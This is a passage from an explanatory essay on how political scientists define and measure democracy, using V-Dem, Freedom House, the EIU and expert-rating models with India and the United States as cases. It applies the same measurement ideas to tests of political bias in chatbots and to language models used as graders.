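Researchers also move back up the levels, revising a definition after seeing how it classifies particular countries. For example, some scholars of Latin America found that their definitions counted countries with elected governments as democracies even when the army held the real power, so they added a requirement that elected officials actually govern.

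Disputes about values enter mainly when a researcher turns the background concept of democracy into a systematized one by choosing a specific definition. Adcock and Collier argued that validity is a later question, and concerns only whether the scores capture that definition. Suppose a BJP supporter rejects a low score for India. If she says that the coders misread the 2024 election, she is criticizing the measurement, and better coders might fix it. But better coders wouldn't help if she says that press freedom has nothing to do with democracy, because she is then criticizing the definition.

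Looking back on this work, Adcock still rejects the claim that one conception of democracy is inherently right. He wants scholars to justify their choice of definition by the "goals and context of research" and to accept that colleagues with other goals will reasonably choose differently. This is good advice for a researcher studying whether democracy reduces inequality, who needs a thin definition because one that included equality would make the question circular. It helps less with a chatbot, because a member of the public who asks about India has no research design on which to base the choice.

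The scheme has another limit. Frederic Schaffer, a political scientist who studies how ordinary people use political words, objects that such work favors meanings that matter to researchers over those that matter to the people they study. If most Indian voters mean something by "democracy" that no index includes, even a valid score will miss it. Adcock thinks Schaffer lumps together scholars with different views, but he accepts that the 2001 standard does not cover research that aims to interpret people's own understandings.

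The levels also overlap more than the table shows. Counting press freedom twice as heavily as the right to vote reflects a view about what matters in a democracy, even though it looks like a technical choice about how to combine indicators. Disputes about values can therefore return at this later stage, where they are harder to notice.

### The same scheme applied to AI

Hanna Wallach and colleagues applied the four levels to AI evaluation in a 2025 position paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They argue that people who evaluate AI systems often go from a background concept to an instrument, such as a set of prompts and a grader, without writing down a definition, so readers have to guess what the score means.

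Abigail Jacobs and Wallach made a related argument in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Computer scientists had proposed many mathematical definitions of a fair algorithm, some of which conflict. Jacobs and Wallach pointed out that fairness is an essentially contested concept, so a disagreement about formulas may be a disagreement about what fairness is.

The same is true of political bias. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Washington Post each measured a different systematized concept, so their tests can give different results for the same model even if none contains an error.

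The four levels also help to sort complaints about the tests. When GPT-5 gave polite non-answers a passing grade in Anthropic's check on its graders, the problem was with the indicator, because the grader misapplied a definition that was clear enough. The complaint that a chatbot could pass the Post's test while always recommending the left-wing policy was about the definition, so a more accurate grader would not have fixed the problem.

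The US federal rules mostly leave "ideological neutrality" as a background concept. A contractor can run a bias test, but neither the contractor nor the agency can show that the test is valid until somebody specifies which meaning of neutrality it should measure.

### How the main indices work

Researchers who rate regimes have to define democracy, choose indicators and combine them. Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen set standards for each task in a 2002 article that is still the usual starting point for criticism. As Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues summarize these standards in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, a measure should include every relevant part of its concept without counting any part twice, and the rule for combining the parts should follow from the concept. If a part is essential, for instance, researchers should multiply the scores rather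 than average them, so that high scores on other parts can't make up for a zero.

The simplest measures sort countries into democracies and non-democracies. Adam Przeworski and three colleagues coded countries themselves from public records, using a definition that requires only contested elections. A country counts as a democracy if voters choose the legislature, voters or the legislature choose the executive, more than one party competes, and a ruling party has left office after losing an election. Every other country counts as a dictatorship. India easily qualifies as a democracy, since voters have removed several national governments, most recently in 2014.

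The last rule can misclassify countries where one party keeps winning fair elections. Botswana's ruling party held power for nearly six decades, so the rule classified the country as a dictatorship, although V-Dem classified it as a democracy for more than 50 years. In 2024 the party lost and handed over power. Przeworski and colleagues knew that their rule would misclassify such cases, and they allowed a later defeat to change the classification of earlier years. They preferred a rule that sometimes errs in a known direction to a coder's guess about what a government would do if it lost.

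Polity, which the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr started, gives more detail. Its researchers use historical sources to score how a country chooses its executive, what limits the executive's power, and how openly political groups can compete. From these they calculate a democracy score and an autocracy score, each from 0 to 10. Subtracting the autocracy score from the democracy score gives a scale from −10 to 10. Users conventionally call a country a democracy if it scores 6 or higher. Polity doesn't measure how many people can vote, so it gave the United States its top score decades before women could vote nationwide. It also has no separate item for press freedom, which helps to explain why India still scored 9 in 2018.

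Freedom House, a Washington-based organization that promotes democracy, has its own analysts and outside experts answer 25 questions worth up to four points each, with 40 points available for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. Baron, Blair and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* that the experts judge rights in practice as well as in law, and that the points add up to a score from 0 to 100, which is accompanied by a label of "free", "partly free" or "not free". According to Knutsen and colleagues, Munck and Verkuilen criticized the scores for lacking a clearly specified concept of democracy, using several overlapping indicators, and adding up the points without justifying the method. They viewed the yes-or-no measure more favorably, since it fits its own definition of democracy, although it can't capture a broader one.

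The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) has its analysts answer 60 questions, partly using opinion surveys. It averages the results for elections, civil liberties, the functioning of government, political participation and political culture. Under this broad definition, high turnout or strong public support for democracy can make up for weaker civil liberties.

### V-Dem's five varieties

V-Dem tries to avoid choosing a single definition. Its researchers identified seven principles in the literature and built indices for five of them:

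- electoral democracy requires free and fair elections, along with the freedoms of speech and association that make them meaningful;
- liberal democracy adds limits on the executive and protection for individuals and minorities;
- participatory democracy adds direct involvement by citizens between elections;
- deliberative democracy adds reasoned and respectful public debate;
- egalitarian democracy adds an equal ability to use political rights, whatever a person's wealth or group.

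The other two are the majoritarian principle, that a majority must be able to carry out its will, and the consensual principle, that the majority must not disregard political minorities. Coppedge and colleagues write that they could not find a coherent way to measure either in full, so V-Dem covers only some aspects of each.

V-Dem typically gathers ratings from five experts for each country and year, from a pool of more than 4,000. According to Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom help run the project, most of these experts are citizens or residents of the country they rate. They answer narrow questions, such as how much violence accompanied an election, rather than scoring "democracy" itself, and the scale for each question describes every possible answer. A statistical model then combines the ratings and adjusts for some experts rating more strictly than others.

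The electoral index has five parts, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials, suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. V-Dem combines them in two ways and takes the midpoint:

Electoral index = ½ × (weighted average of the parts) + ½ × (product of the parts)

In the average, elected officials and suffrage each get a weight of one eighth, and the other parts get a quarter each. Averaging lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, while multiplying makes every part essential. Coppedge and colleagues see merit in both. Fraudulent elections make universal suffrage nearly worthless, which favors multiplying. But Switzerland before 1971, where women could not vote in national elections, was far more democratic than Italy under Mussolini, because the Swiss could organize, protest and read independent newspapers.

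Suppose a hypothetical country scores 1 for both elected officials and suffrage, 0.6 for both clean elections and association, and 0.5 for expression. The weighted average of these scores is 0.675 and their product is 0.18. V-Dem's electoral index is the mean of those two figures, about 0.43. The usual minimum for a democracy is 0.5, so the country would qualify under the weighted average alone but not under V-Dem's formula.

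The liberal index then combines the electoral index (E) with a score for the liberal component (L), which covers courts, the legislature and civil liberties:

Liberal index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

V-Dem's researchers chose the exponent so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect liberal score gets 0.5 overall. The formula also makes liberal institutions count for more where elections are strong. Raising the liberal score from 0 to 1 adds about 0.67 to the overall score of a country with an electoral score of 0.9, but only about 0.29 if the electoral score is 0.2. The participatory, deliberative and egalitarian indices use the same formula.

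### Kind or degree

Przeworski and colleagues argued that a country either is a democracy or isn't. In their view, some democracies are better than others, but a country where the rulers can't lose an election is not even partly democratic. Kenneth Bollen and Robert Jackman had argued in 1989 that democracy is always a matter of degree and that a yes-or-no measure lumps very different countries together.

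Collier and Adcock responded in 1999 that both camps relied too much on claims about what democracy really means. They thought the choice of measure, like the choice of definition, should depend on the research question. A yes-or-no measure makes sense for studying how long democracies survive, because the researcher needs a start and end date for each one. Knutsen and colleagues note that in recent cases elected leaders have mostly concentrated power gradually, by weakening courts, the press and civil society. A yes-or-no measure based on contested elections would be close to useless for studying this kind of slow decline, because it would record no change and then, perhaps, a sudden collapse.

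This seems right, and it means that neither kind of measure is neutral on the question "Is India still a democracy?" The word "still" suggests a yes-or-no answer, which would treat democracy as something a country either is or isn't. A chatbot that instead places India on a scale treats democracy as a matter of degree.

### From a score to a label

Most people who cite V-Dem use its regime labels rather than its numerical scores. The labels come from *Regimes of the World*, a 2018 article by Anna Lührmann, Marcus Tannenberg and Staffan Lindberg. Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive. Electoral autocracies hold them, but the elections are not free or fair enough. A country is an electoral democracy if it scores above 0.5 on V-Dem's electoral index and experts also rate its elections as sufficiently free, fair and open to several parties. Liberal democracies meet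 these criteria and also score highly on limits to executive power, civil liberties and equality before the law.

The data contain no natural boundary at 0.5. Coppedge and colleagues describe 0.5 as the level beyond which people tend to consider a country an electoral democracy "in a minimal sense". They also report that their index correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with versions that use other formulas, so the choice of formula barely affects countries' ranking. But formulas that rely more on multiplication give lower scores on average. If the cut-off stayed at 0.5, changing the formula could therefore change whether a number of countries count as electoral democracies, even though the ranking would stay nearly the same.

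V-Dem marks countries near a cut-off with a plus or minus sign. It also publishes a range around each score, and a country whose range crosses the cut-off belongs to a "grey zone". In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Thirteen of the democracies could be autocracies, and eight of the autocracies could be democracies, so the number of democracies might be anywhere from 74 to 95.

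V-Dem sets these ranges to cover 68% of the probability, which is fairly narrow by statistical standards and leaves about 16% on each side. A country just outside the grey zone therefore still has roughly a one in six chance of belonging on the other side of the line, according to the model. The ranges also reflect only uncertainty about the ratings, so disagreement among political scientists about the definition of democracy does not widen them.

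Headline figures can depend on how large countries near a cut-off are classified. Nord and colleagues report that 74% of people live in autocracies. That figure includes Indonesia and Mexico, which are both in the grey zone and together have about 5% of the world's population. India has nearly 18%, so the figure would fall to about 56% if V-Dem counted it as a democracy. The world's average level of liberal democracy is back to that of 1995 if every country counts equally, but back to that of 1978 if countries are weighted by population. Nord and colleagues prefer to weight by population because they want to describe the average person's experience, which is reasonable but makes the result depend heavily on India.

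### India and the United States

The main indices give the two countries these labels:

| Index | Year covered | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | 2025 | Electoral autocracy | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal |
| V-Dem | 2024 | Electoral autocracy | Liberal democracy |
| Freedom House | 2024 | Partly free (63 out of 100) | Free (84 out of 100) |
| EIU | 2024 | Flawed democracy (7.29 out of 10) | Flawed democracy (7.85 out of 10) |

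Neither V-Dem nor the EIU treats India as a borderline case. V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy from 2017 onward, as the Indian news outlet Madhyamam reported, and Nord and colleagues place it outside the grey zone. V-Dem recalculates past years with every release, so the date could change. The EIU scores India well inside its "flawed democracy" range of 6 to 8. Measurement error of the kind V-Dem reports therefore probably can't explain the disagreement.

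Differences in definition explain much of the disagreement. V-Dem's electoral index measures more than elections, since half of the weight in its average goes to freedom of expression and association, and its multiplication step lowers the score of a country that is weak on either. A country can therefore hold elections that the ruling party might lose and still score below 0.5. The EIU index only averages its components, which include participation and political culture. The yes-or-no rules of Przeworski and colleagues don't consider the press or the courts.

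A country's classification also depends on which labels an index uses. Freedom House rates India "partly free," which leaves open whether it is a democracy. The EIU puts India and the United States in the same category, while V-Dem classifies the United States as a democracy and India as an autocracy. A chatbot could accurately report any of these results, and each would leave the user with a different impression.

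The United States lost V-Dem's liberal democracy label for the first time in more than 50 years because of what happened between elections. Nord and colleagues report that the score for legislative limits on the president fell by a third in 2025, the first year of Trump's second term. Between 2023 and 2025, the score for civil rights and equality before the law fell from 0.94 to 0.82, and the score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 to 0.73. Scores for the elections themselves stayed stable. V-Dem also marks the United States as possibly still belonging in the liberal category, a qualification that a short news story or chatbot reply could easily leave out.

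When V-Dem announced the report, its founding director, Lindberg, said the United States would "fall even further" if its election indicators declined too, and called the 2026 midterms a critical test. Democrats won both houses of Congress that November. Their win is strong evidence that the governing party can lose, which is all that a thin definition of democracy requires, but it doesn't restore the limits on the president that V-Dem recorded as weakening in 2025.

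### What the governments and their defenders reply

India's government has rejected such ratings for years. When Freedom House downgraded the country from free to partly free in 2021, the information ministry called the report "misleading, incorrect and misplaced". It pointed out that parties opposed to the BJP governed many Indian states after elections run by an independent body. This is a serious argument if democracy means contested elections, but a much weaker answer to Freedom House, which gives most of its points to civil liberties. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissed the raters as "self-appointed custodians of the world". He was objecting to who does the judging, and changing the definition of democracy would not resolve that objection.

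Trump's defenders argue that an elected president who takes control of federal agencies makes government more democratic, because voters can remove a president but not a career official. Trump used this argument in his February 2025 order to justify tighter presidential control of independent agencies. Nord and colleagues call the underlying theory, that the president alone should control the executive branch, a "fringe" doctrine, which is a contentious word for a view with prominent supporters on the Supreme Court. However, the word appears in their commentary, and the ratings come from the country experts. The report carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not V-Dem's official position, and V-Dem's steering committee endorses the main indices but not the four labels.

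Modi's and Trump's defenders both rely on something close to the majoritarian principle, one of the two that V-Dem could not fully measure. Under that principle, a court or legislature that blocks an elected leader may be obstructing democracy, but stronger checks always raise a country's score on V-Dem's liberal index. A defender of either leader could therefore accept every rating by V-Dem's experts and still reject the label.

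That defense has limits, because a majority can only rule if it is free to change its mind. If a government controls what voters hear or jails the people they might vote for, its majority is weaker evidence of what the public wants. So even a committed majoritarian has reason to care how far Indian editors censor themselves and whether prosecutors single out the opposition. Those are factual questions, but nobody can observe the answers directly, and V-Dem's scores depend on how a handful of experts use a rating scale.

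## How can statistics separate a rater's standards from the thing rated?

Suppose two experts rate how freely Indian newspapers can criticize the government, and one answers "mostly" while the other answers "somewhat". They may disagree about India, perhaps because one knows of more editors who backed down. Or they may agree about what happens in Indian newsrooms but disagree about how much freedom "mostly" requires. A plain average of their answers treats these two situations alike.

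The model V-Dem uses to combine expert ratings is meant to separate the two by estimating each expert's standards and each country's condition at the same time. It is a form of item response theory, which educational testers use because a pupil's marks depend on both the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the questions. The same calculation could in principle separate a grader's strictness from a chatbot's slant, but its assumptions suit country experts better than graders who are political opponents.

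### From a perception to an answer

Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, treat each country's true position in each year as a latent variable on a continuous scale. They call it z. A rater perceives it with some error:

perception = z + error

The errors are random and average out to zero. Their typical size, σ, differs from rater to rater.

The rater then turns her perception into one of a few answers using thresholds, the points on the latent scale at which she moves from one answer to the next. If there are four answers, she has three thresholds, τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃. She answers 1 if her perception is no higher than τ₁, 2 if it is between τ₁ and τ₂, 3 if it is between τ₂ and τ₃, and 4 if it is above τ₃. She doesn't know these numbers, and the model estimates them from her answers.

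The probability that she gives answer k is the probability that her perception lands between thresholds k−1 and k:

Pr(answer = k) = F((τₖ − z) / σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) / σ)

Here F(x) is the probability that a random error, measured in units of σ, is no greater than x. V-Dem uses the normal distribution, or bell curve, for F. The formula uses minus infinity for the lowest answer's missing lower threshold and plus infinity for the highest answer's missing upper threshold.

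Say that the true value for Indian newspapers is 0.4 and that both experts make errors of typical size 1. Rater A has thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. She answers 3 if her perception falls between 0 and 1, which happens when her error is between −0.4 and 0.6. The normal distribution gives that a probability of 0.38. Rater B is stricter, and each of her thresholds is 0.8 higher. Their answers have these probabilities:

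| Rater | Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, 0, 1 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| B | −0.2, 0.8, 1.8 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Rater A's most likely answer is 3 and Rater B's is 2. Over many such cases, A's answers would average 2.85 and B's 2.15. Both raters perceive the same thing equally well but use the scale differently, so anyone who saw only their answers would wrongly conclude that B thinks less of Indian press freedom. Statisticians use the term differential item functioning for systematic differences in how raters map the same perceived case onto the same answer scale.

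Pemstein and colleagues point out that five experts who all choose "mostly respected" on a question about political killings may still disagree about how much killing took place. A lenient expert who perceives a bad situation can give the same answer as a strict expert who perceives a better one.

### Strictness and unreliability

Raters also differ in how large their errors are. The model represents this with a discrimination parameter, β = 1/σ. If the true value rises from 0.4 to 1.4, the probability that Rater A gives the top answer rises from 27% to 66%. For a rater with the same thresholds but errors twice as large, it rises only from 38% to 58%, so her answers are weaker evidence of which country is freer. If β is close to zero, a rater's answers are nearly noise. When the model combines the ratings, it gives more weight to raters with higher discrimination.

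To tell a strict rater from an unreliable one, the model needs cases that several people have rated. Suppose A gives three countries 2, 3 and 4, and B gives the same countries 1, 2 and 3. B ranks them as A does but is always one step lower, which is evidence of higher thresholds. If another rater gives them 4, 2 and 3, no set of thresholds can reconcile that order with A's, and at least one of them must have made errors. (Real estimates need far more than three cases.)

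V-Dem has found large differences in standards among its experts. Its historical experts, who mainly rate the years before 1900, also rated 1900 to 1920, and many of them scored the same countries and years higher than other experts did. Pemstein and colleagues think this is probably because conditions were worse in most countries before 1900, so specialists in that period expect less. V-Dem adjusts the starting point for the historical scores by the average difference between the two groups. This makes the groups comparable by adopting the modern experts' standard, but the overlapping ratings can't be used to show that this standard is better.

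Language models that grade political answers show a similar pattern. In *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies graded the same 12,318 pairs of opposing political passages. The share they judged even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, so the strictest grader failed about five times as many pairs as the most lenient. But the graders agreed on which topics had the most failures and which side got the better passages. Graders with different thresholds would produce this pattern, though Amayuelas and colleagues did not fit a threshold model. If perceived imbalance is normally distributed, the thresholds of the strictest and most lenient graders are about 0.8 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between A and B.

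Anthropic made a correction of this kind by hand when it adjusted Claude's cutoff for hedged answers to match GPT-5. The change aligned the two graders but did not show which grader's standard for hedging was correct.

Repeated ratings can make raters look more reliable than they are. Experts give many northern European countries top marks for every year since the Second World War, and if V-Dem's model counted each year separately, it would treat those marks as dozens of independent agreements. V-Dem therefore counts any period in which no expert's rating changes as a single observation. Testers of chatbots should probably take similar care. Anthropic's test, for example, uses each topic in nine types of task, and a grader who misjudges the topic may make the same mistake in all of them.

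### Comparing experts on different countries

Most V-Dem experts rate only one country. If experts on Norway give higher marks than experts on India, Norway may be freer or the experts on Norway may be more lenient, and their ratings alone can't show which. This matters for the label "electoral autocracy" because V-Dem applies the same cut-off to every country.

V-Dem deals with this partly by recruiting bridge coders, who rate a second country over a long period. An expert on India who also rates decades of Sri Lankan history lets the model compare the thresholds of the two countries' experts. But few people know two countries well enough to do this. *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2018) found that, in an earlier release of V-Dem's ratings of political killings, the experts behind a typical observation had rated only four other countries between them. For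 18% of observations, the experts had rated no other country.

Lateral coders rate several extra countries, but only for one year, usually 2012. They sometimes rate a country quite differently from its own experts, and including their ratings directly made some countries' scores jump in that year. V-Dem now uses lateral ratings only to estimate thresholds. Pemstein and colleagues concede that including these ratings directly should in principle make the estimates more accurate, so they have given up some accuracy to keep each country's trend smooth.

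Anchoring vignettes, short invented cases that all raters can score, are the remaining source of overlap. V-Dem's vignettes mention no real country or year. One on political killings might describe a state where police killed two opposition organizers and a court then convicted the officers. If one expert says this state "mostly" respects freedom from political killings and another says "somewhat", the difference is evidence about their thresholds, because both were given the same facts. V-Dem has included vignettes in every survey round since 2016. They are optional, but close to 80% of returning experts have sometimes answered them. After each round, the project reviews the vignettes and replaces some of those that experts ranked inconsistently.

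Many experts still have little overlap with anyone abroad, so the model also uses their colleagues' ratings. It assumes that the thresholds of experts on one country cluster around a country average, and that country averages cluster around a world average. If the few India experts who rated other countries are strict, the model estimates that the rest are probably somewhat strict too.

Where even this is not enough, the estimate stays close to an average of the ratings, weighted by each expert's stated confidence. V-Dem adopted this fallback after a more neutral starting assumption gave odd results. For example, the earlier assumption lowered the Netherlands' score on political killings for 2013–14, the only period in which every expert agreed that there had been none. The fallback fixes such cases, but the model then corrects for strictness only where it has enough overlapping ratings to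 detect it. Pemstein and colleagues say they cannot rule out remaining problems in comparing countries.

### Tests against plain averages

Nobody knows the true level of political killings in every country, so real data can't show whether the model is more accurate than an average. Marquardt and Pemstein, who both helped to develop V-Dem's model, used simulations instead. They started from V-Dem's ratings of political killings, treated the average for each country and year as the truth, and kept the real pattern of who rated what. They generated ratings from simulated experts with known flaws. The experts' reliability was equal, moderately varied or highly varied, and their thresholds either matched or differed in one of six ways. The researchers simulated each of the 21 combinations three times.

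One study compared plain averages with six item response models and an older scaling method. When the experts were equally reliable and shared the same thresholds, the item response models did about as well as the average. As the experts became more varied, models that estimated reliability outperformed the others. The version closest to V-Dem's, which estimates reliability and a separate set of thresholds for each expert, was the safest general choice. A simpler version, which only shifts all of an expert's thresholds up or down together, did better when such shifts between experts were very large.

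In the hardest simulations, about 18% of experts rated backward, giving higher marks when the true value fell. Models that estimated reliability still came much closer to the true values than those that did not. The item response models also did well when no expert rated more than one country.

These results are good evidence that such models handle strict and careless raters well. They don't show that V-Dem's scores are right, because the researchers chose the true values in the simulation and the simulated experts' errors had no common direction. For some purposes, the choice of model also matters less than these results suggest, since the plain average of the real ratings had a correlation of 0.89 or higher with the scores from all six item response models.

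### Language models as raters

Researchers have begun to fit these models to ratings by language models. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, studied nine of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1, on a collection of social media comments that more than 11,000 people had already rated for hatefulness. Each rater answers ten questions about a comment, from whether it is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol used a many-facet Rasch model:

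log(odds of answer k over answer k−1) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − strictness of the rater − threshold for answer k

This model is simpler than V-Dem's. Each rater has a single number for strictness, meaning how much it takes before she calls something hateful. That number moves all of her thresholds together, and every rater has the same discrimination parameter. When Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments and questions at the positions implied by human ratings, all nine language models had lower strictness than the median person. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher strictness, with a correlation of 0.52.

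The order of the questions also affected the ratings. When the question about genocide came first instead of last, most of the models were less likely to give hateful ratings. For the open model GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing a more hateful answer over the one below it fell by almost half. A political grader's ratings might similarly depend on whether its instructions list refusals before or after one-sided coverage.

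The study also found a problem that an ordinary check of agreement would have missed. "Strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree", but the language models' thresholds were out of order on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. The models still agreed closely with each other on most questions, including the one about violence.

Correlations can also hide differences in standards. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) compares language models with V-Dem's experts on 54 questions about each country in 2023, and warns that a high correlation shows only that the two identify similar tendencies. If a language model rated every country one step lower than the experts did, its ratings would still correlate perfectly with theirs.

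A grader's thresholds can also depend on the wording of its instructions. Choi, Park and colleagues test this in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) by making trivial changes to a grading prompt, such as a typo, an extra line break or a synonym. They treat each version as a separate rater with its own thresholds and discrimination, while holding the quality of the answers fixed. If the estimates change much between versions, they consider the grader too unstable to compare with people. They apply the method to seven language models that grade summaries, conversations and images.

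Choi and colleagues also point out that a grader that uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale provides no data on where its lower thresholds are. The same problem could easily arise with political slant. If a grader never marks a reply "strongly right", its ratings can't show whether it has a very high threshold for that label or was never given a strongly right reply.

Most of this work takes human ratings as the standard. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) notes that earlier studies, including several on the automated scoring of student work, mainly test whether language models are reliable and agree with people. Human ratings are a reasonable standard for an essay on photosynthesis but a less reasonable one for political slant, because people disagree about slant along the same lines that the test is supposed to measure.

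### When the raters are political opponents

V-Dem's model assumes that every expert knows "which direction is up", as Pemstein and colleagues put it. It therefore rules out negative discrimination, in which a higher true value makes an expert less likely to give a higher answer. This assumption is safe for political killings, since no expert thinks that more killings mean more freedom from them.

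A statistical model can separate raters' standards from the chatbot replies they rate if the raters differ mainly in their thresholds, meaning where they draw the lines between categories. Whether they do depends on the question. Suppose Democrats and Republicans rate replies from "strongly left" to "strongly right". Most of them would agree that a reply favoring gun control is to the left of one favoring gun rights, even if they disagree about where the middle is. The model can handle that disagreement because it is mainly about thresholds. But if they rate how fair each reply is, one side may rank the replies in the opposite order, which a difference in thresholds can't explain.

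For example, suppose ten Indian voters rate two replies to the question "Is India still a democracy?" for fairness, from 1 to 4. One reply stresses competitive elections and the other stresses pressure on the press. Seven critics of the BJP give the first reply 1 and the second 3. Three supporters give the first 4 and the second 1. The plain averages are fairly close, at 1.9 and 2.4. If the supporters followed this pattern on many replies, a model that can't give them a negative discrimination would estimate their discrimination as near zero. Its estimates for the two replies would then reflect almost only the critics' ratings, so the divided panel would appear to clearly favor the second reply.

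With five voters on each side, the model would have no good way to choose. It could treat the critics as reliable and the supporters as noise, or the other way around, and both would fit the ratings equally well. The simulations with 18% backward raters offer little comfort here. Those raters were wrong by construction, whereas a political minority may be right or may simply value different things. (Some models add a separate dimension for the rater's viewpoint instead of treating it as error.)

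Even when everyone agrees on the direction, the model gives less weight to raters who differ from their peers in irregular ways. Marquardt and Pemstein explicitly assume that the average expert is unbiased after allowing for different thresholds. A rater who is consistently stricter or more lenient than the others therefore loses no weight. But suppose nine liberals and one conservative rate a chatbot's slant, and the conservative notices loaded wording about immigration that the others miss. His ratings match theirs on most topics and differ on some, which no single set of thresholds can explain. The model would estimate that he makes larger errors. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if he were the only one who had noticed something real.

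The model also gives each rater one set of thresholds for all the cases she rates on a question. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may use different thresholds for different countries, and are looking for ways to allow for it. This is probably usual among partisans. A BJP supporter may want strong evidence before accepting that Modi's government put pressure on a newspaper, but much less before accepting the same about an opposition-run state government.

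Language models can also be stricter about attacks on some groups than on others. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term to their statistical model for the group that each comment attacks, and 82 of the 126 combinations of language model and group differed significantly from what the rater's general strictness predicted. Given how people had rated the comments, all nine language models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general strictness predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful. A tester could add the same kind of term for the party that a reply criticizes. But Sachdeva and Boudol could estimate these differences only because they had human ratings to establish how hateful each comment was. If the human raters had double standards, this method would not detect the same double standards in a language model.

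### A lean that everyone shares

The rating model depends on z only through its distance from the thresholds, so adding the same amount to z and to every threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A reply at 0.4, rated by someone with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, has the same probability of each rating as a reply at 1.2, rated by someone with thresholds at −0.2, 0.8 and 1.8. If every rater's thresholds shift by the same amount, no number of ratings can reveal the shift.

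V-Dem sets zero by convention, starting from a scale on which the average case is zero. This does little harm when researchers want to know whether India is freer than it was in 2010. It is a much bigger problem when they measure slant, because people usually want to know where the midpoint is. If a tester sets zero at the average of all the replies tested, the average reply is balanced by definition, even if every chatbot leans the same way. The tester could instead use the point that the typical rater calls balanced, but a mostly liberal panel and a mostly conservative one would put that point in different places.

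A shared lean can also affect only some cases. If all the experts on a panel were too harsh on religious conservatives, they would lower the scores of countries where religious conservatives govern and change the ranking. Because the experts would agree, the model would assign them high reliability. Marquardt and Pemstein acknowledge in a footnote that choosing experts with no bias, or with varied biases, is hard to do and hard to check. Determining whether V-Dem's experts do share a lean requires other evidence.

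An outside anchor, a case whose position is known, can help by showing where raters' thresholds are, but somebody has to write it and decide its position. V-Dem's team writes each hypothetical case, or vignette, to fall near the boundary between two answers and gives the model a starting value for it, which the ratings can then adjust. Vignettes also work only if raters understand them the same way and judge them as they judge real cases, which partisans may not do. A voter could apply a strict standard to an unnamed ruling party that jails a journalist and a looser one to the BJP. The vignette would then measure a threshold that she doesn't use for India.

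Anchors for political slant are harder to agree on. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a language model as a judge and gives it two sample responses to each request, one meant to be left-wing and one right-wing. The judge scores a chatbot's reply relative to these samples, from 1 (strongly left-wing) to 5 (strongly right-wing), with 3 as balanced. Suppose that on an agreed scale where 0 is balanced, the left-wing sample is mild, at −1, and the right-wing one is extreme, at 3. A score of 3 would then correspond to their midpoint, 1, and a balanced reply at 0 would score 2, or somewhat left-wing, because the right-wing sample is more extreme than the left-wing one.

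Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, tried to avoid human judgment by using language models as the anchors. They trained a liberal and a conservative version of both GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. All six models, including the two ordinary versions, then responded to 105 political statements, 105 times each. The researchers fitted one item response model to whether a language model avoided taking a position and another to which way it leaned when it took one. This improves on quizzes that force an answer, since the ordinary GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position 93% of the time and the ordinary Llama model 55%.

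The measure of lean is less convincing. Wachter and colleagues took it as a sign of balance that the ordinary models fell between their liberal and conservative versions, but almost any model would fall between two copies of itself trained in opposite directions. People also chose the liberal and conservative training texts, so the measure relies on human judgment at that stage instead. Wachter and colleagues list the dependence on these reference models as a limitation.

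Real politicians and judges are another option, because their records are public. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked language models how they would have ruled in 1,749 US Supreme Court cases and placed them on one scale with the justices. They set the scale's direction using the conservative Antonin Scalia and the liberal Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Every model fell to the left of Chief Justice John Roberts, but most looked fairly moderate by the Court's standards. When the researchers compared models with American voters on 46 policy questions, every model came out on the Democratic side, and some were further left than the average strong Democrat. The questions and statistical methods also differed, so the comparison group can't explain the whole difference in results. Still, someone could cite the same study to call these models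 either moderate or strongly left-wing.

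## Can all the coders, human or machine, lean the same way?

V-Dem's rating model can correct for one expert who is stricter than her colleagues, but it can't detect when all the experts become stricter together. In 2024 two American political scientists, Little and Meng, argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that this might have happened. They pointed out that the evidence for a worldwide decline in democracy comes largely from expert ratings, while plainer facts, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little decline. Several groups replied in the same journal, some with new tests for a lean shared by a whole panel of experts.

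A lean that all coders share distorts a trend only if the lean changes over time. Whether India is *still* a democracy is partly a question about a trend, so it matters whether experts today apply the same standard as experts did twenty years ago.

### Facts that need little judgment

Little and Meng call an indicator objective if qualified people with the same information would all give the same answer. By that definition, the winner's vote share in a presidential election is objective, but V-Dem's question about whether an election was free and fair is not, because an expert has to judge, for example, whether any errors were "largely unintentional".

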